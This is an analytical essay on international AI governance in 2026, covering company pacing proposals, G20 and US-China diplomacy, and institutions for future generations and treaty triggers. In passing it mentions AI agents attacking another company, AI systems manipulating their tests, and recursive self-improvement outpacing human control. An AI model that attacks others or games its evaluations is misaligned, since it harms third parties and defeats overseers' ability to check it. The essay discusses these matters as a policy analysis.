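US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific point of agreement, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and no autonomous AI in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government gives up much by saying so, because few generals want a weapon they cannot control. Neither can easily check whether the other complies, either. An inspector might confirm that an officer approved a strike, but not whether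 the officer understood the AI's advice or had time to question it.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued its new limits on remote access to advanced chips, and China was threatening to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the talks were friendly but produced no major breakthrough. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, their cooperation on AI could suffer.

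### Two companies ask for limits

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals to restrict their own industry. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined an American law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the risk assessments would cover models that companies use only internally, which Europe's law mostly leaves out, and government agencies or authorised auditors could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could also stop training of models above a certain capability until safeguards were good enough.

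The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds a better successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same. Anthropic has already started a 14-day wait of its own.

Suppose a company builds each model with the help of the previous one, and cannot start on the next until the wait is over. This is how many models it could build in a year:

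| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait makes little difference while building a model takes months. The 90-day wait would roughly halve the pace today. If automation cut the building time to ten days, the 90-day wait would reduce the company's output from 36 models a year to about four, giving people time to study each model before it shapes the next.

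Real companies would slow down less than the table suggests, because they could keep working with older models during the wait. They might also update one model continuously and claim they had not built a new one.

Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 employees from developing capabilities to safety and security work, according to La Nación.

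If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also says that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. If so, Anthropic was giving up some of its competitive position, but outsiders cannot confirm that it would otherwise have been ready to start training in November.

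OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could be relaxed as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

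OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards the thresholds with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5. OpenAI regards perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ score for a model, and has published its own progress even though rivals could learn from it.

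A common measure would help, because people cooperate better when they know where a threshold is. But perplexity scores are comparable only if every company uses the same test text. Models can also gain abilities from later training that does not make them better at predicting ordinary text, so a dangerous model might still fall within the limits. OpenAI did not propose anyone to enforce the limits.

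Both companies might benefit from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes this complaint about Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He also asks who would control the regulators once they had the power to shut AI down. Rules that favor the leading companies could still benefit the public. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and its support helped to protect the ozone layer. But the leading companies' stake in the rules is a good reason to let people outside those companies write them.

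Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) points out that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so international coordination is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

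Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes people can build it safely. He and Lifland disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take. The American lead could provide much of the time needed if the work takes a year or two, but an American law would be only a first step if it takes ten.

### From Miami to Manchester

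Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on the same day that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had told him in a letter that it believed AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain". It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

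This warning was about harm that had not yet happened, but recent attacks made it easier to take seriously. Burnham said that an AI-assisted attack the week before had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He also said that Britain had seen more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he hopes to include: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami.

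The United States is hosting the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), so by early December the summit had produced nothing on AI. The prospects for an agreement were poor. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said in September that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The American agenda includes AI mainly as a source of innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*.

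Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together after the 2008 financial crisis. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that Politico expected him to avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One senior figure familiar with the plans compared them to a "coalition of the willing", in which some countries act without waiting for everyone. But Brown was dealing with a crisis that had already hurt every major economy, while Burnham is asking for rules before most people have suffered and needs the US and China to agree.

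The timetable is also slow compared with the pace of AI progress. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about eightfold between Burnham's speech and the Manchester summit. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long.

Britain plans to seek international agreement before it passes an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting protects British companies from being the only ones under strict rules, but it also means that one American refusal could delay protection in Britain. By contrast, the United States banned CFCs in spray cans before there was a treaty, and the ban later gave it more reason to want one.

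On 4 December King Charles presented ten principles for AI, developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. One is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles are not meant as a system of regulation. Companies can support prudence in general and still disagree about every particular delay.

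### Is alarm working, or is competition winning?

An optimist could say that alarm is producing coordination unusually quickly. The White House accord came eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, about half the time countries took to adopt two conventions after Chernobyl. Rival companies are now asking for laws that would restrict them. Their promises are weak, but so was the first ozone treaty, which governments strengthened after they saw the hole over Antarctica.

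A pessimist would reply that competition still determines what the promises contain. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause before the incidents and has since offered a delay of weeks. The United States signed a voluntary accord with its companies while tightening its chip limits on China. Trump says the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Neither the United States nor China has accepted a legal limit on how fast it develops AI.

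The pessimist has the better case about the measures now in force. Europe's AI Act and California's SB 53 bind developers, but lawmakers passed both before the 2026 incidents. Since then, companies and the two leading powers have agreed only to voluntary measures or to talk further. This reverses the usual pattern, in which strong rules follow the harm. Strong rules may just need more time, since governments took 21 months to write a treaty after the Titanic sank, and fewer than five months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face.

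The AI record also gives some support to the moderate version of the claim. People who saw the danger early did get binding rules before a disaster, but those rules don't limit how fast AI advances. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers agree to limit the yearly growth in frontier capabilities. AI was much less capable then, and slowing down would have meant giving up less, but companies kept racing. By November 2026 OpenAI was again asking for common limits, this time after its own agents had attacked another company.

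Anthropic's delay is one of the few sacrifices a company has made without being forced to by an incident of its own. According to Freedom Bunker, the company has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A longer delay would be better evidence of foresight than another declaration, especially if Google kept releasing new models. It would also make Anthropic's position harder to sustain, because each extra week would give its competitors more of a lead.

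## What could make early coordination more likely?

Governments could adopt rules that reward long-term thinking, but the politicians who would have to pass them look only a few years ahead. Some critics argue that people who care about future generations don't need a special institution, and that people who don't care won't create one.

Concern about long-run risks rises and falls, so people could start coordinating while it is high, even if it is usually low. Californians, for example, voted for $4.1 billion of flood control the year after Hurricane Katrina. An office set up at such a time could keep working after most people had lost interest. Similarly, countries passed laws against discrimination when enough people cared about it, and those laws still restrain people who don't care about it.

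In *Representing future generations*, a talk from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, John looks for reforms that governments could adopt now and that their successors would not repeal within an election cycle. He would leave riskier experiments to small jurisdictions.

### Four reforms to government

John and MacAskill propose four reforms, all of which a national parliament would have to adopt. The first is a research institute inside government that chooses its own subjects and reports publicly on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. The US Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. It produced 750 studies, and in a 1990 survey 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful. One analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. The office cost roughly $20 million a year, or less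 than $500 million over its lifetime, so it would have paid for itself if even 1 per cent of that saving was due to its work.

The second is a "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. They would serve for about two years and earn as much as legislators, without having to win elections or fund campaigns. John and MacAskill think a government that ignored their advice would damage its reputation. No country had a permanent futures assembly when they wrote. Ireland set up a temporary citizens' assembly in 2016, with 100 members. Its advice led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and helped shape Ireland's climate plan. But living people already cared about both issues. And in Hauser's experiments, voting protected later players only when the result bound everyone, so advice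 may not be enough.

The third is a posterity impact statement, modelled on the environmental impact statements that many countries require. Legislators would have to publish a bill's likely long-term effects before passing it. Sponsors of a harmful bill could face embarrassment, or could have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A bill introduced in Britain's House of Lords would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead. John would prefer no cut-off at all, because politicians can delay harms until after it. If a policy saves £1 billion now and does £3 billion of damage in year 30, a 25-year assessment would count only the saving.

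The fourth reform, a second chamber of parliament that would represent only future generations, is much more radical. No bill could become law without its consent. Its members, most of them ordinary citizens picked at random, would receive pensions that depended on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. A 40-year-old member would have a personal reason to care about the country in 30 years. In one version, later members of the chamber would set the pensions. They would supposedly judge fairly because their own successors would judge them, but each group could also approve generous pensions for its predecessors and hope for the same treatment. John and MacAskill call this proposal speculative.

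### Who would the guardians answer to?

The physicist Jess Riedel thought these proposals neglected public choice, the branch of economics that assumes officials pursue their own interests as other people do. He asked how a research institute would resist capture by short-term interests, and why a government body would do the job better than academics with grants. He also asked what would make assembly members serve future people, since nobody would enforce that duty or tell them how they were doing. He suspected people would use posterity statements to block projects they disliked for other reasons.

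John replied that governments already have more expertise than they can absorb, so they need a source they trust. Professional associations or a lottery could choose the institute's researchers to keep it independent. He said the assembly's purpose was to remove the elections and fundraising that get in the way of people's existing concern for the future, and it did not need to create more. He found the question about impact statements hardest. People have often used environmental reviews to delay projects on flimsy grounds, and forecasts about the distant future are even harder to check. An independent institute could write the statements instead of politicians, but he was unsure whether that would solve the problem.

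Riedel's questions all stem from the fact that future people cannot reward an office that serves them well or replace one that doesn't. The office will tend to respond to those who can, such as the ministers who set its budget. John's safeguards reduce the pressure that people alive today put on the office, but they cannot give future people a way to exert any.

### What happened to offices for future generations

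Several countries have tried something like this.

| Body | What it could do | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, from 1993 | Its 17 members of parliament respond to a government report on the future in each term, but seldom handle bills | Parliament made it permanent in 2000 |
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations, 2001–2006 | Demand information from the government, comment on bills and ask for time to do so, which could delay them | Parliament appointed no successor and later abolished the post |
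| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations, 2008–2012 | Investigate complaints, take part in court cases and call on polluters to stop | Parliament replaced the post with a deputy ombudsman who had fewer powers |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, from 2016 | Review public bodies and make recommendations, which they must follow or publicly explain why not | A second commissioner took over in 2023 |

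John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that offices with a veto or similar powers are currently too partisan to survive. The two weaker bodies lasted longer, which is consistent with that conclusion, but weak bodies can be shut down too. The Office of Technology Assessment had no power over legislation and its readers valued it, yet a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

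The effects of the surviving institutions are hard to measure. John describes the Finnish committee as a think tank, and a think tank's influence on particular laws is difficult to trace. The Welsh commissioner's office costs about £1.5 million a year, less than 0.01 per cent of the Welsh government's budget. Its best-known success came in 2019, when the government cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway that the commissioner had opposed. The First Minister gave both the cost and the environmental damage as reasons, so the government might have cancelled the road on cost alone. Even so, the office would repay its cost if it made one such mistake slightly less likely each decade.

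These bodies address the domestic part of the problem. None of them could make another country act, so they would help most with dangers a country can reduce on its own.

### Agreeing in advance when to slow down

Politicians who will not act now to prevent a distant danger may still promise to act if it comes closer. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the United States and China make such a promise about AI. She is a Harvard fellow who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that fights money laundering. In her view, the two countries do not need to share values or agree on how fast to develop AI, because neither gains from losing control of its AI.

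They would agree instead on early warning signs. Her examples include rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI systems do on their own, more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their tests, and unusual increases in computing power. If the signs appeared and safeguards were behind, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before AI reached the dangerous capability.

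This makes the promise easier to give, because people who think the danger is remote, like the sceptical forecasters in the earlier example, expect never to have to keep it. The two governments would have to adopt the signs first, although companies have already experimented with their own. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

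People can still break a promise when the time comes to keep it. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause after competition had given it more to lose by pausing. US banking law is meant to prevent this kind of backsliding. Since 1991, regulators have had to restrict a bank when its capital falls below set levels, and if capital falls to 2 per cent of assets, they generally have 90 days to take the bank over. These triggers did not prevent heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund after 2008, because capital tends to fall only after loans have gone bad. Silicon Valley Bank still met its capital requirements shortly before it failed. A trigger therefore has to measure something that changes before the harm occurs, and choosing that measure takes some foresight.

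Rivals also need to know whether the other side has kept its word. Wagman thinks verification will never be perfect, but that it could deter cheating by making discovery likely enough and the consequences serious enough. Suppose a country gains 20 if it cheats in secret and loses 50 if the other side finds out. On average, it loses by cheating if the chance of discovery is above 29 per cent (20 divided by 70). But if secret development could win lasting dominance worth 1,000, the chance of discovery has to be above 95 per cent. So the trigger should come early, while a secret lead is still worth little.

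### Clubs that outsiders want to join

Some governments could start without waiting for the United States and China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and members of the European Union to set common conditions for access to their markets. AI companies would have to test their models before release and accept independent audits. Most of these governments have no leading AI company to protect, so they would give up little by moving first. Companies that refused the conditions would lose many customers.

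The Montreal Protocol's trade rules are the best evidence that this can work. But these countries' power comes mainly from their customers. According to the Korea Times, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China has 15 per cent and the European Union has 5 per cent. Like the EU's AI Act, such rules would also fail to cover most models that companies use only for their own research.

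Rival clubs could also keep each other too small to last. Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন* describes China's new AI cooperation organisation, which has 38 countries, and a competing American-led group called Pax Silica. In the earlier example with ten countries and a trade ban, a club with five members would break up. Each member would get 1.5 from the safeguards and lose 2.5 in trade with the five outsiders, for a total of −1, but it would get 2 if it left. A club attracts countries only once it has most of the market, so the first members have to believe that others will follow.

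A club could also try to pressure a rival directly. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. Such a threat works only if China believes the restrictions will end once it agrees, since otherwise it has no reason to sign. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the United States may not need a deal with China to regulate its own companies. That would at least let one country begin while the others negotiated.

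### Building the inspections and the drafts early

Technical experts can remove one obstacle to an agreement early by working out how to check compliance before any government has agreed to it. In 1976 an international group of scientists began planning a network to detect underground nuclear explosions. They tested parts of it several times over the next two decades. When countries adopted the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, the network was ready to be the basis for its monitoring system, which has since detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The treaty still has not entered into force, though, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

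For AI, the equivalent would be counting chips, which Continuations, a personal blog, compares to the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips pass through only a few points in the supply chain, and inspectors could visit large data centres, sometimes at short notice. In a stag hunt, these checks would make each side more confident that the other was holding back. Chip makers and the countries where they operate could start counting chips without a treaty. The Korea Times proposes a slowdown to allow time for this work, but the nuclear scientists did theirs while both superpowers were still testing bombs.

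Governments can also write rules in advance and keep them for a crisis, as Chatham House recommends. This costs little, and a few officials can do it without persuading voters. Having rules ready helped governments act quickly after Chernobyl.

Without such preparation, a government may be left with extreme choices. In June 2026, US government action made two of the most capable American AI models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Rasser (2026) uses the episode to argue for a middle option in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A prepared plan could, for example, restrict a model's riskiest uses while leaving the rest available. Officials may be willing to act sooner if they have a moderate option.

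But whoever writes the draft has great influence when the crisis comes. Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. Legislators had little time to ask which of those powers would have prevented the attacks. Publishing a draft early, while people can still debate it calmly, would reduce this danger.

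### A standards body for AI

Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combined several of these designs in an article for Foreign Affairs on 3 December. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI, and instead proposes an international standards body based on FATF and the organisations that set rules for aviation and shipping. These bodies check whether governments regulate their companies properly, rather than inspecting the companies themselves.

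The AI body would work like this:

1. Governments found it with a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, which is faster than a treaty.
2. Members agree on standards. They might require outside safety tests, prohibit models that pose severe biological risks, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict oversight.
3. Each country writes the standards into its own rules. These are public, so the body can check them without sending anyone to California.
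4. The body certifies the countries that meet the standards and names those that don't.
5. Members restrict their AI trade with the countries it names.

Members could refuse to import AI services from such a country or to sell it chips and cloud computing. Many countries without a frontier model control something that AI companies need. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Germany supplies their optics, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply essential materials for making chips. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. For monitoring, the body would use data from companies that rent out computing power, and leading developers would share information directly.

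An organisation like this can start small. FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7, a group of rich democracies. Its membership has since grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It puts those that fall short on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. Banks often stop doing business in blacklisted countries because they risk huge fines and losing the ability to handle dollars. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that even being on the grey list reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

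Listing changes what governments do, and FATF can act quickly. It adopted rules against terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, but by then it had twelve years of experience. It did not publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000, eleven years after it began. Trager expects the AI body to take months to build. That is plausible for the declaration and the first standards, but optimistic for a threat of listing that governments would fear.

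The effect on crime is less clear than the effect on laws. By FATF's own count in 2022, about three-quarters of countries had satisfactory laws, but far fewer enforced them well. A United Nations estimate from 2011 suggested that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of criminal money. Wagman argued in Fortune (2026) that past regimes, including the one against terrorist financing, held "imperfectly but consequentially". An imperfect regime may be good enough for money laundering, where preventing some crimes is a gain even if others continue, but it may not be enough for AI if a single uncontrolled system could harm everyone.

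FATF also has trouble with powerful members. It suspended Russia in 2023 but did not put it on the black list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Listing the United States would be even harder. A Dutch government that cut off American companies would risk retaliation from a country it depends on for defence. The US government has already said it will press the G20 not to create new AI oversight bodies. Trager's proposed body could therefore begin without the United States, but its main sanction would be weakest against the country with most of the world's AI computing power. It might still help by giving American companies a single set of rules to meet abroad and a future president an existing body to join.

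### What if the early rules are wrong?

An institution that acts early may act on a bad forecast. In the 1970s many experts believed oil production would peak by the 1990s. A government institute for the long term might well have agreed and recommended stockpiling foreign oil, which would have made heating and transport more expensive for the poor. A permanent office might also have defended that advice longer than a temporary commission would.

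Like Amodei's critics, Lee worries in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* that early rules would protect the companies already ahead. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) reports a related suspicion that the leading companies want their own executives to become gatekeepers. It argues for a strong UN role because countries in Africa and elsewhere mostly use AI that others have built but may suffer more than their share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs it causes.

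Yet it is hard to make rules both quickly and fairly. A UN negotiation gives every country a voice, which can let a few countries stop the rest, as happened at Antalya. FATF can move faster partly because 40 members write rules for about 200 countries and territories. Those rules have hurt some of the others, which had little part in writing them, because banks have also closed the accounts of honest charities and businesses in places the banks considered risky. An AI body could invite poorer countries to help write its standards from the start, but each extra member would make agreement slower.

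Expiry dates are one protection against mistakes, because they let people drop a bad rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995 after seeing how it worked. But expiry dates also give short-sighted governments a chance to drop a good rule, as they did with the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons. A possible compromise is to make the institution permanent and let its technical limits expire unless members renew them. Limits on AI would need frequent revision anyway, and if one lapsed, the organisation would still be there to write the next.
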